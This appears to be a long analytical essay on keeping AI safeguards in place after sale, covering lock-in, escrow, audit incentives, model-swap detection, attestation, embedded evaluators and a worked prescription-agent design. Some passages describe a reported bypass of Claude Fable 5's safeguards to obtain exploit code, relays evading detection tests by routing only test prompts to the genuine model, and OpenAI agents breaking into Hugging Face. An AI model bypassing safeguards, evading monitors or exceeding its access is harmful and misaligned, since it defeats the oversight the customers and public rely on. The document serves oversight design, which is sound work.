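Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later because of a US government order. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) attributes the order to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The order barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given only to selected partners. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

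The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks. With such checks, Anthropic might have kept serving Americans.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model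 it tested could write the same demonstration. This weakens the case for singling out Fable 5, though the vendor ran the tests itself and the government's reasoning is not public.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so customers got back a slightly different product. They were lucky that the model was only three days old when they lost it, since few could have come to depend on it, and that Anthropic's other models kept working. A waterworks that had relied on Fable 5 for two years would have had only hours to replace it.

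### Trains that would not start

Vendors can also use support to control customers. In 2022 several trains built by Newag, a Polish manufacturer, would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired members of the Polish hacking group Dragon Sector to find out why. In December 2023 they reported that the trains' software would lock a train under certain conditions, such as when it had stood still for a certain number of days or when its GPS position matched a competitor's repair yard.

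Newag denies putting any such function in its software. It has suggested that somebody else altered the code, and said that the hackers' interference endangered railway safety. It sued the researchers and the workshop for alleged copyright infringement and unfair competition, and a Warsaw court began hearing the case in August 2024. Polish prosecutors also opened an investigation. The accusation remains unproven, but the dispute showed that the operators, despite owning the trains, couldn't tell whether a stop was for safety or commercial reasons without hiring people to reverse-engineer the software.

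The same uncertainty could arise with AI. If a vendor's dosing system stopped working after another company had serviced it, the vendor could say, sometimes truthfully, that it was protecting the public from unapproved changes.

### Why leaving is hard

A customer that can leave has some influence over a vendor that neglects safeguards. Michael Garland, a lawyer who specialises in government purchasing, describes how customers lose that influence. In August 2025, US federal agencies got access to ChatGPT and Claude for $1 per agency. By May 2026, such deals had brought AI to 3.4 million government users.

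An agency can move its documents and chats to another vendor fairly easily, but not a fine-tuned model or an AI agent set up to use one platform's tools. Garland fears that AI prices will follow the pattern of office software, for which one department now pays Microsoft $930 million a year. But rivals may still make switching easier.

Lock-in affects safety as well as price, because a vendor has less reason to pay for monitoring when its customers can't leave.

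### What customers can ask for

Walter (2026), in *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question*, advises companies to negotiate for notice of changes, continued use of an old version for a transition period, export of their data, and a right to terminate. Walter also advises them to have a backup plan before they depend on the product. The cases above suggest that these terms protect against different failures.

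| Case | Fixed version | Advance notice | Copy in escrow | Second supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Would have avoided it | Time to test | Not needed | Would have helped |
| Second Sight | No help with broken parts | Little help | Only if someone made the parts | None available |
| Cursor | Only while access lasted | Yes, 76 days | Unlikely, as the vendor was solvent | Would have helped |
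| Fable 5 | No | Vendor had none to give | Controls would probably cover the copy | Would have helped |
| Newag trains | No, if the locks were there at delivery | No | Code could have been inspected | Allegedly what the locks targeted |

A vendor can agree to provide a fixed version, which means it keeps running the version the customer tested. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer dated versions to businesses that build on their models. They eventually retire these versions, and Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before doing so. A fixed version protects the customer from unexpected changes like the GPT-4o update, but the vendor needs computing capacity and staff to maintain several old models at once. The contract also has to specify what is fixed. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by adding a classifier, without retraining the model, so a customer with a "fixed" model could still have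 had its programming requests suddenly blocked.

A notice period helps if it is longer than the time the customer needs to switch. If the water company needs six months to test a replacement and get it approved, 76 days leaves it more than three months short. But longer notice can delay urgent repairs, and a vendor that discovers a dangerous fault shouldn't have to wait six months to fix it. Contracts can allow these repairs immediately if the vendor explains them and the customer can appeal afterwards.

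**Testing before updates.** The Pentagon tested each new version of Claude Gov before accepting it, and a smaller customer could do the same with a copy that isn't connected to anything dangerous. Rare faults make this expensive. Suppose a new version recommends a bad dose in one situation out of every thousand. The chance that n randomly chosen test situations reveal at least one bad dose is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

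With 300 tests that is only 26%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. Somebody has to know the right answer to each test. Customers in the same industry could share the work by pooling their tests, as long as the vendor didn't train its model to pass them.

In an **escrow** arrangement, a neutral company holds a copy of the software or model and releases it to the customer if a specified event occurs, usually the vendor's bankruptcy. The copy has to include the filters, settings and test results as well as the trained parameters, or the customer will get a model without its protections. The customer also needs computers that can run it and engineers who understand it. Most customers probably won't get escrow for a leading AI model, because the vendor would have to hand its most valuable asset to another company that thieves could target. Escrow is more realistic for a small specialised model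 like the one at the waterworks. Even then, the customer should have the escrow company do a trial release once a year to check that the copy runs.

After a release, the customer has a static deployment and nobody to repair it. Second Sight's patients would have needed a factory and a trained technician as well as the designs. A maintenance fund that the vendor pays into with each sale and cannot withdraw from would help more with repairs, though it would raise the price.

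The water company could keep a rival vendor's model configured and tested as a backup. It would then pay for two sets of tests and two sets of staff training, and the backup would be useless if nobody had updated its settings for a year. Models from different companies may also share faults, especially if they learned from the same data. An older model from the same vendor would have been enough for a suspension like Fable 5's. Fable 5 now does something somewhat similar by passing blocked requests to another Claude model, Opus 4.8.

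### A frozen version keeps its faults

Security engineers reasonably object that a fixed version keeps its faults and gives attackers longer to find them. Conditions can also change after training. If a new factory has opened upstream since a dosing model was trained, its training data may not include the chemicals that now reach the river.

How long it is reasonable to freeze a version depends on how quickly the old one becomes dangerous and how risky the updates are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new version has a 1% chance of causing an accident in its first year, and that this rises by one percentage point in each further year without updates. An annual update brings the figure back to 1% but adds a one-off risk of its own, because it may introduce a new fault. That risk is 2% if nobody tests the update and 1% if the customer does. Adding up the risks gives these totals, in percentage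 points:

| Years in use | Frozen | Annual updates, untested | Annual updates, tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | 13 | 9 |

If u is the risk each update adds and g is the yearly growth in the old version's risk, the two policies are equally safe after 2u/g years. That is four years if nobody tests the updates and two if the customer does. A customer that tests updates carefully therefore has reason to freeze for a shorter time. If attackers were using a known flaw, g would be so large that even a few weeks' delay might be too long.

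The customer can also freeze only the model and keep accepting fixes to the software around it, after a short test. That would preserve behaviour the engineers have learned to work with and still close most ordinary security holes, though it wouldn't correct a fault in the model itself.

### Stopping or continuing when support ends

Some systems will eventually lose support whatever the contract says, and someone will have to decide whether they should keep running. It is best to decide this before the sale, because afterwards a customer that depends on the system has a reason to think it safe, and a vendor with a new version to sell has a reason to call the old one dangerous.

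Whether an unsupported system should keep running depends on what happens to people if it stops. Switching off a retinal implant takes away a patient's artificial vision, so the implant should normally stay on, with warnings about what nobody can repair any more. A hiring tool can stop with little harm because staff can read the applications. The waterworks can safely stop the dosing system only if it still has people who can dose by hand, and after some years of automation it may not. The company would have to pay for regular practice to maintain that skill.

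It also matters which safeguards ended with the support. Losing the vendor's monitoring is less serious if the customer owns an independent guard that limits the dose. DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that trust in an AI system should depend on what it can change and how hard the change is to undo. By that standard, an unsupported system that gives advice can stay in use longer than one that acts.

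The danger usually grows with time, so the answer may be to continue for a limited period. Suppose dosing by hand costs the water company $2,000 a day. Running the system without support adds $500 a day in expected harm at first, and this figure rises by $50 every day as faults accumulate. The expected harm on day t is

500 + 50t

The harm reaches $2,000 after 30 days, and the system should then stop dosing by itself. But if the company bears only 30% of the harm, as in the earlier example, its share doesn't reach $2,000 until day 124. Left to itself, the company would run the system about three months too long.

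An expiring licence, like the one proposed earlier for the dosing system, could prevent that by running out 30 days after support ended. An independent body should confirm that repairs had stopped, because a vendor that could start the countdown on its own would have the kind of power Newag is accused of taking. The body could extend the period if the engineers needed more time to find a replacement.

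### Following products after the sale

Cases in the news can't show whether most vendors or only a few abandon their safeguards. Researchers could find out by choosing, say, 200 AI products sold in the same year and following them for five years. They would record each safeguard at the time of sale and check every few months whether it still worked, how long the vendor took to repair reported faults, and how much notice it gave of changes. They would also have to count safeguards that vendors strengthened and keep following products whose makers had gone bankrupt.

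Anyone with access to a hosted model can check for unannounced changes without the vendor's cooperation by sending it the same test requests each month. Published usage policies are even easier to compare over time. Monitoring services and repair teams are harder to observe from outside, so researchers would need records or staff interviews.

Even if few vendors drop a safeguard in any one year, the losses add up over a long contract. If 5% of vendors dropped an important safeguard each year, about 23% would have dropped it after five years, and a waterworks that keeps its equipment for twenty years would need to plan for losing it. If the rate were 0.5%, about 2.5% would have dropped it after five years, and a notice clause with a tested fallback might be enough for most customers.

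The most informative products to follow would be those that no longer make money, because a vendor that repairs a popular product may be protecting its sales. A vendor that still repairs faults three years after the last sale is keeping its promise at its own expense.

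## Whether outsiders can check what the parties do

A vendor that stops repairing faults has no reason to announce it, and neither does a customer whose engineer has stopped reading the doses. Regulators can't fine a company for a breach that nobody reports. Splitting control between the firms doesn't prevent neglect either, because neither firm needs the other's approval to stop doing its work. Someone outside both firms therefore has to check, though that person will also have incentives.

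### Auditors who worked for the polluter

The best evidence on checkers' incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could decertify an auditor for false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

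Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. It covered 473 plants, about half of which, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
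- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, and most of their readings were just below it. The colleges repeated the measurements and found 59% of readings over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance, and the new rules cut that to about 5%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they also reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come simply from recruiting better auditors.

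Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and it fell most at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had good reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants. Honest audits might have achieved much less under a regulator that never acted.

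The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that they support one another. For example, without repeat checks, an auditor could accept the better pay and still take a bribe.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the water company's inspector would lose $50,000 of future work if a repeat check exposed a false annual report. If repeat checks cover 20% of reports, lying costs the inspector $10,000 on average. The company gains $30,000 a year by dropping the engineer's review, so it could offer a bribe that leaves both better off. To rule that out, repeat checks would have to cover more than 60% of reports or, at 20% coverage, the inspector would have to stand to lose more than $150,000.

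### When an honest test gives the wrong answer

In Gujarat, anyone who measured the smoke properly could find the true level of pollution, but Volkswagen's diesel cars were harder to check. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the car's speed. The pollution controls worked fully during the test, but the software turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted the deception and said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

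Random assignment and better pay would not have helped here, because even an honest laboratory would have passed the cars. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Anyone checking an AI system likewise needs tests that the vendor and the model can't easily tell apart from normal use.

AI evaluators often disagree about what to measure, a problem that neither case had. Two competent people who measure the same smoke should get about the same number. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers say that results often generalize poorly to situations outside the test, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. Gujarat's methods should therefore work well for narrow questions, such as whether an engineer catches planted errors. They are less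 helpful for deciding whether a general-purpose model is safe, because two evaluators might honestly disagree.

### Testing whether somebody has swapped the model

A customer of a hosted model sees only its answers. The company running it could save money by substituting a smaller model or a quantised version, which stores the model's parameters less precisely. It might also redirect requests to another model at busy times, without meaning to cheat anyone. In either case, the customer's pre-sale tests may no longer apply.

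A customer can check whether a service is running the promised model by sending the same questions to the service and to a copy known to be genuine, then comparing the answers. A single mismatch doesn't show that the model is different, because models choose their words partly at random. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that even with that randomness switched off, answers from various services never exactly matched those from their own copy of the same model. A useful test therefore has to compare the overall pattern of many answers.

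The team tried several such tests against substitutions it had set up itself.

| Test | What it can detect | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model what it is | The model's family, if the vendor hasn't interfered | Quantised versions; a hidden instruction to give another name |
| Train a classifier on writing style | A different model, with about 98% accuracy in earlier work | Quantised versions, where accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing |
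| Compare the statistical pattern of answers | Quantised versions of some larger models | Most quantised smaller models; a substitute that handled only 20% of requests |
| Compare scores on standard exams | A much weaker model | Most quantised versions; a vendor that sends exam questions to the real model |
| Compare the probabilities the model gives each word | Even small changes | Everything, if the vendor doesn't reveal them or the customer has no copy |

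One large model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge exam, and its quantised version scored 77.8%. Most customers wouldn't notice such a small loss. But an average score is little evidence of how a model handles rare situations, and Cai and colleagues warn that quantisation may unintentionally affect safety. The water company would learn more by repeating its own tests on floods and faulty sensors.

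Later work has made some of these tests much cheaper. When asked to pick a random number or colour, each language model tends to give some answers more often than others. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, used this tendency to check relays, companies that resell access to other developers' models. Their test asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with stored answers from the genuine model. It detected most complete swaps among 16 models. The team estimated the cost of an audit for four models, and it was less than five cents for each.

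A dishonest relay could send only a share π of requests to the substitute. The difference between the two patterns of answers then shrinks in proportion to π, so the number of requests needed to detect it grows roughly as 1/π². A test that needs 250 requests to catch a complete swap would need about 6,250 to catch a swap of one request in five, which would still cost only about a dollar. A more serious problem is that the relay might recognise the odd questions about colours and send only those to the real model, much as Volkswagen's software detected laboratory tests.

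Miao and colleagues found that the test can also raise false alarms when a model's settings or hidden instructions change, even though nobody has replaced the model. Long conversations make detection less reliable too, because a model that takes over partway through tends to copy the style of the one before. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) reports that a classifier's detection rate fell from 0.97 to 0.72 when DeepSeek took over from Claude Sonnet. Other tests wrongly flagged genuine models after long conversations. Tian suggests giving the genuine model the same conversation history before comparing answers, which seems sensible but again requires access to the genuine model.

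A relay's customer can usually get a baseline for comparison from the original developer. If the customer suspects the developer itself, it may have only the service's past answers to monthly test requests like those suggested earlier. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes how to measure how far such answers have moved. Such changes may be common. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites an earlier study that found significant shifts in a third of the machine-learning services it tested, though these were not language models. These methods can reveal a change but can't establish whether the vendor removed a safeguard, fixed a fault or merely altered the model's tone.

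### How attestation works

In attestation, a computer proves which software it is running. It relies on a protected area of the processor that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter.

1. **Measurement.** As the software and the model load, the processor calculates a hash of them, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single parameter of the model would produce a different hash.
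2. **Signature.** The customer sends a fresh random number. The processor signs that number together with the hash, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The random number stops the vendor from replaying an old report.
3. **Comparison.** The customer uses the manufacturer's public key to check the signature, then compares the hash with the one for the approved version. If they match, the customer can send its data over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

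Attestation would catch the quantised versions that most of the other tests missed. Cai and colleagues ran a small model with and without this protection on an Nvidia chip. With 64 requests at once, the protected version produced about 3% less text per second. With a single request the loss was about 15%, but a busy service rarely handles one request at a time. The larger obstacle is that vendors have to offer attestation, and most of what a customer pays for is secret. If the vendor won't publish the model, an outside body has to examine it privately and publish the hash of the version it examined. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer in place of the vendor.

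As in the Pentagon's case, a matching hash can confirm that the customer is running the version it tested, but can't show whether that version is safe. Attestation also doesn't show how anyone uses the output. The processor at the waterworks could prove that the right model and guard were running, but not that the engineer had read an alert.

### Records that are hard to alter

To find out what happened after the model gave its answer, an inspector needs records. The party that keeps them may want to change them after an accident. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable by linking each entry to the one before it:

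hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is the function that calculates a hash, and hₙ is the hash stored with entry n. If the water company rewrites Tuesday's entry, Tuesday's hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The company could recalculate them all to hide the change, so it must also send the latest hash to an outsider, such as the public health laboratory, at the end of each day. The laboratory can then tell whether anyone has rewritten an earlier day's entry.

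None of this helps if the company never records an event. An independent count can expose some gaps. If the pump counts 300 dose changes and the log contains 280, the inspector knows to ask about the other 20. The inspector also can't tell from the log whether the engineer read a dose before approving it, so the planted errors described earlier are still useful.

Customers have good reasons to keep logs private, since a hospital's log contains patients' details and a military log may contain classified plans. Hashes help because the laboratory can hold them without seeing what the entries contain. When the laboratory inspects, it can choose a few entries at random, and the customer has to produce those entries. If 5% of the entries record changes that the engineer approved outside the permitted limits, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them with a probability of about 95%.

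Sampling is poor at catching rare abuses. If an agency ran one illegal search among a million lawful ones, a sample of 60 would almost certainly miss it. The inspector could instead run an agreed search program on the customer's own computers and take away only a count of suspicious entries, using attestation to prove that nobody had altered the program. This would protect most of the secrets, but the program would find only the kinds of abuse its designers had thought of. A military customer might refuse even this, leaving outsiders to rely on inspectors with security clearances or on leaks.

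### Evaluators inside the AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models for a short time before release. On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month six companies signed a White House accord that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

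On 15 October, Anthropic began giving outside evaluators employee-level access, starting with six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company can't veto METR's findings. Evaluators in a lower tier have narrower access and need permission to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report.

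OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised access to some internal resources, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo's terms are the most detailed and differ noticeably from METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
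|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves staff in advance; Apollo must involve OpenAI if others make contact |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, trade secrets or technical reasons |
| Publishing | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

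Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This protection is useful, but readers would learn only that something was missing.

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI concedes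 in its announcement that METR's work will be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but anyone can check the concession, which is in a footnote.

Access also has to last long enough. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at the company. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and reported that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

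Employees may be the best source for an evaluator who doesn't know where to look, so their freedom to talk matters. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, colleagues who believe the two may now say less to evaluators.

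The main weakness compared with Gujarat is that the companies still choose their own evaluators, and in at least one case the company also pays them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund an evaluation by the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

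An evaluator chosen by the company can still be critical. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR can be blunt partly because its reputation depends on bluntness. A consultancy that hopes to sell the company other services may find it harder to be blunt.

Requiring annual audits, as Illinois is due to do from 2028, wouldn't solve this by itself. Gujarat's audits were compulsory too. Anthropic has proposed a US law that comes closer to the successful experiment. According to The Decoder, developers of the most capable models would have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. Repeat checks by a second evaluator would strengthen the proposal.

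All these arrangements cover only the vendor. METR can't see customer data at Anthropic, and none of the evaluators has any reason to visit a waterworks or read an employer's ranking of job applicants. If the vendor keeps its promises and the customer doesn't, an evaluator embedded there probably won't notice.

### What companies disclose about their own incidents

Without inspectors, the public depends largely on journalists and on what companies choose or have to reveal. One of the few compulsory public records is the risk disclosure that companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must file. It must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and companies can be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) examined whether these filings had warned of the kinds of harm that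 the companies' AI systems went on to cause.

The team collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had supplied or used the systems involved. It sorted both into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination and security flaws. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after the event, so the team could compare the earlier filings with the later ones.

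| Did the filings mention this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Filings mentioned the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. This is roughly consistent with the cost calculation at the water company, because a harm spread across the public often costs a company nothing.

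Customers had also given less warning than vendors. Companies had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in their filings for 58% of incidents involving AI systems they had supplied, but for only 24% of incidents involving systems they had used from another supplier. A job applicant treated unfairly by a hiring tool is therefore less likely to find a warning in the employer's filings than in the vendor's.

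Even these figures overstate disclosure, because they count a company as disclosing a risk if it mentioned only the general type. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases. But the share of incidents whose type of risk the company never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Some of that improvement may be boilerplate, since most companies that had already mentioned a risk left the passage unchanged after an incident or revised it only in general terms.

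The databases rely on news coverage, so they miss incidents that journalists didn't report. The study also leaves out companies that don't file with the Commission, including OpenAI and Anthropic. AI models did most of the sorting, although a human who checked 100 incidents largely agreed with them. These limits make the exact percentages uncertain, but they can hardly explain the gap between 67% and 2%, which also appeared when the team compared different harms within the same companies.

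### An experiment on AI auditors

Nobody has yet repeated Duflo and colleagues' pollution-audit experiment for AI. Researchers could recruit 200 organisations that use AI in similar work and, with their agreement, plant one known breach in each, such as a disabled alarm or a week of deleted log entries. Half the organisations would choose and pay their own auditor. The other half would get a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a common fund and subject to repeat checks. The auditors would know that some breaches were artificial but not which ones.

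If the chosen auditors reported 40 of their 100 breaches and the assigned auditors reported 60 of theirs, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers would also need to ask the auditors afterwards, in confidence, what they had seen, because an auditor who found a breach and kept quiet needs different incentives, while one who never found it needs better access or tests.

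The experiment should then run for another year or two to see whether the organisations with assigned auditors maintain their safeguards better. Some audit results should go to a regulator that can impose penalties and the rest only to the organisation's managers, to find out how much the threat of punishment matters.

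## A design worked through: an AI agent that renews prescriptions

Repeat prescriptions are a good case for trying these safeguards together, because a wrong renewal can hurt a patient and so can switching off the AI agent. This example uses an invented hospital system and invented figures. The hospital system receives 400 renewal requests each working day from patients with long-term conditions such as high blood pressure. The vendor hosts the agent, which reads the patient's record, asks about side effects and drafts a renewal. A clinician then approves or refuses it.

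In January 2026 Doctronic began a similar service in Utah, renewing prescriptions through an AI chatbot after the state waived some of its licensing rules. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs on a fixed list. If pharmacy records show a different dose from the one on the patient's label, the request goes to a physician. Doctronic deals directly with patients, so the state does some of the supervising that a hospital would do in the invented case.

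### Four questions about each safeguard

The hospital starts with five safeguards. For each one, the designers ask who controls it, what that party would gain by dropping it, who would notice, and what would then happen to patients.

| Safeguard | Who holds it | Gain from dropping it | Who would notice | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose limits | Hospital, whose administrator can edit them | Fewer requests for clinicians to handle | Probably nobody outside the hospital | Some get doses they shouldn't |
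| Clinician review | Hospital | Staff time | The reviewers, though the log still shows approvals | More wrong renewals get through |
| Monitoring | Vendor | The cost of running it | Nobody, until a fault spreads | The same error reaches many people |
| Updates | Vendor supplies them; hospital accepts them | Vendor saves on repairs; hospital saves on testing | Hospital, if it tests | Old faults remain or new ones arrive |
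| Shutdown | Either party | Vendor keeps its fee; hospital avoids a backlog | Clinicians who asked for a stop | Known errors continue |

Machinery designers already consider why a worker might want to defeat a safety guard. Asking who gains extends this to the motives of the vendor and the hospital's managers. Patients don't appear in the column on who would notice, because someone who receives their usual tablets has no reason to suspect that nobody checked whether the tablets were still suitable.

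Shutdown needs particular care because it can also harm patients. Medical Economics (2026) quotes a warning that people who run out of blood pressure pills and wait three weeks for an appointment may skip doses, which raises their risk of a stroke or heart attack.

### How the review wears away

At first the clinicians spend 45 seconds on each of the 400 requests, which takes five hours a day. Then the hospital cuts staff, leaving two hours for the work, or 18 seconds a request. This kind of pressure is easy to foresee. An executive at Intermountain Health, a large Utah hospital system, expects up to 40% of today's healthcare providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

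Suppose four of the 400 drafts each day contain a harmful mistake, and that clinicians catch 80% of these when they spend 45 seconds on each draft but only 30% when they spend 18 seconds. The number they miss rises from 0.8 a day to 2.8, which adds 500 missed mistakes over a year of 250 working days. Most of these mistakes do little damage, so suppose the average cost is $400. The staffing cut then causes $200,000 of harm a year.

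At $100 an hour for clinicians' time, the cut saves the hospital $75,000. If the hospital bears 30% of the harm, as the water company did, it loses $60,000 and has a net gain of $15,000.

### Giving the agent a smaller job

In the redesigned system, the agent can renew a prescription only if nothing has changed since a clinician last wrote it. A separate guard program on the hospital's own computer checks the drug, the dose, the length of supply, and the dates of the last visit and any necessary blood test.

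Another simple program ranks the requests by risk, giving points for things like advanced age, poor kidney function or a long list of medicines. Clinicians spend three minutes on each of the riskiest 40, which again takes two hours. The other 360 go to the pharmacy without a clinician seeing them.

| | Full review | After the staffing cut | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a clinician reads | 400 | 400 | 40 |
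| Time for each | 45 seconds | 18 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Clinicians' time a day | 5 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Harmful renewals missed a day | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.8 at best guess |

The last figure depends on how well the two programs work. Let g be the share of harmful drafts that the guard blocks, and s the share of the remaining ones that the ranking puts among the 40. If clinicians catch 90% of the mistakes they see in a three-minute review, the number missed each day is

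4 × (1 − g) × (1 − 0.9s)

If the guard blocks half the harmful drafts, the ranking must put two-thirds of the rest among the 40 to do as well as the full review did. If the guard blocked none, the ranking would have to put eight-ninths of all harmful drafts there.

If the guard blocks half, the rate of harmful mistakes among the 360 unreviewed renewals can be at most 1 in 540. To be 95% confident that the rate is this low, clinicians would need to check about 1,620 such renewals, chosen at random, and find no harmful mistakes. That would take 81 hours at three minutes each, and the hospital should do it before relying on the redesign.

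Utah's checks on Doctronic were somewhat lighter. Under the original agreement, a physician reviewed renewals for the first 250 patients before they reached a pharmacy, and would review renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. After that, physicians would review 5–10% of renewals each month. Even if the first 1,250 reviews found no harmful mistakes, they could only rule out, with the same confidence, a rate above about one in 417. The state has since tightened the early stage by requiring each group of medicines to have its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is sensible because reviewing renewals of allergy tablets reveals little about how safely the system renews blood thinners.

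Utah mostly measures how often physicians agree with the AI. Legion Health, which runs a similar pilot for psychiatric medicines, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. But a physician who skims will agree with nearly everything, so the hospital should count harmful mistakes instead, and test its reviewers by planting mistakes for them to catch, as at the waterworks.

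An unchanged prescription must also still be suitable. A dose of the diabetes drug metformin that was right last year may be too high if the patient's kidneys have since got worse. Medical Economics reports that the Doctronic pilot excludes drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring, yet the agreement's list includes metformin and the thyroid drug levothyroxine, for which doctors normally order periodic blood tests. Under the agreement, the AI must ask about such tests. The hospital's guard can also block renewal when a test is overdue, because it can read the patient's record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should need such access.

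### Too many requests for two hours

The requests that the guard blocks also need a clinician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's AI declined to recommend renewal in 28% of cases in its first five months. At that rate, the hospital would have 112 blocked requests a day, and spending three minutes on each would take more than five and a half hours, longer than the original review of all 400 requests.

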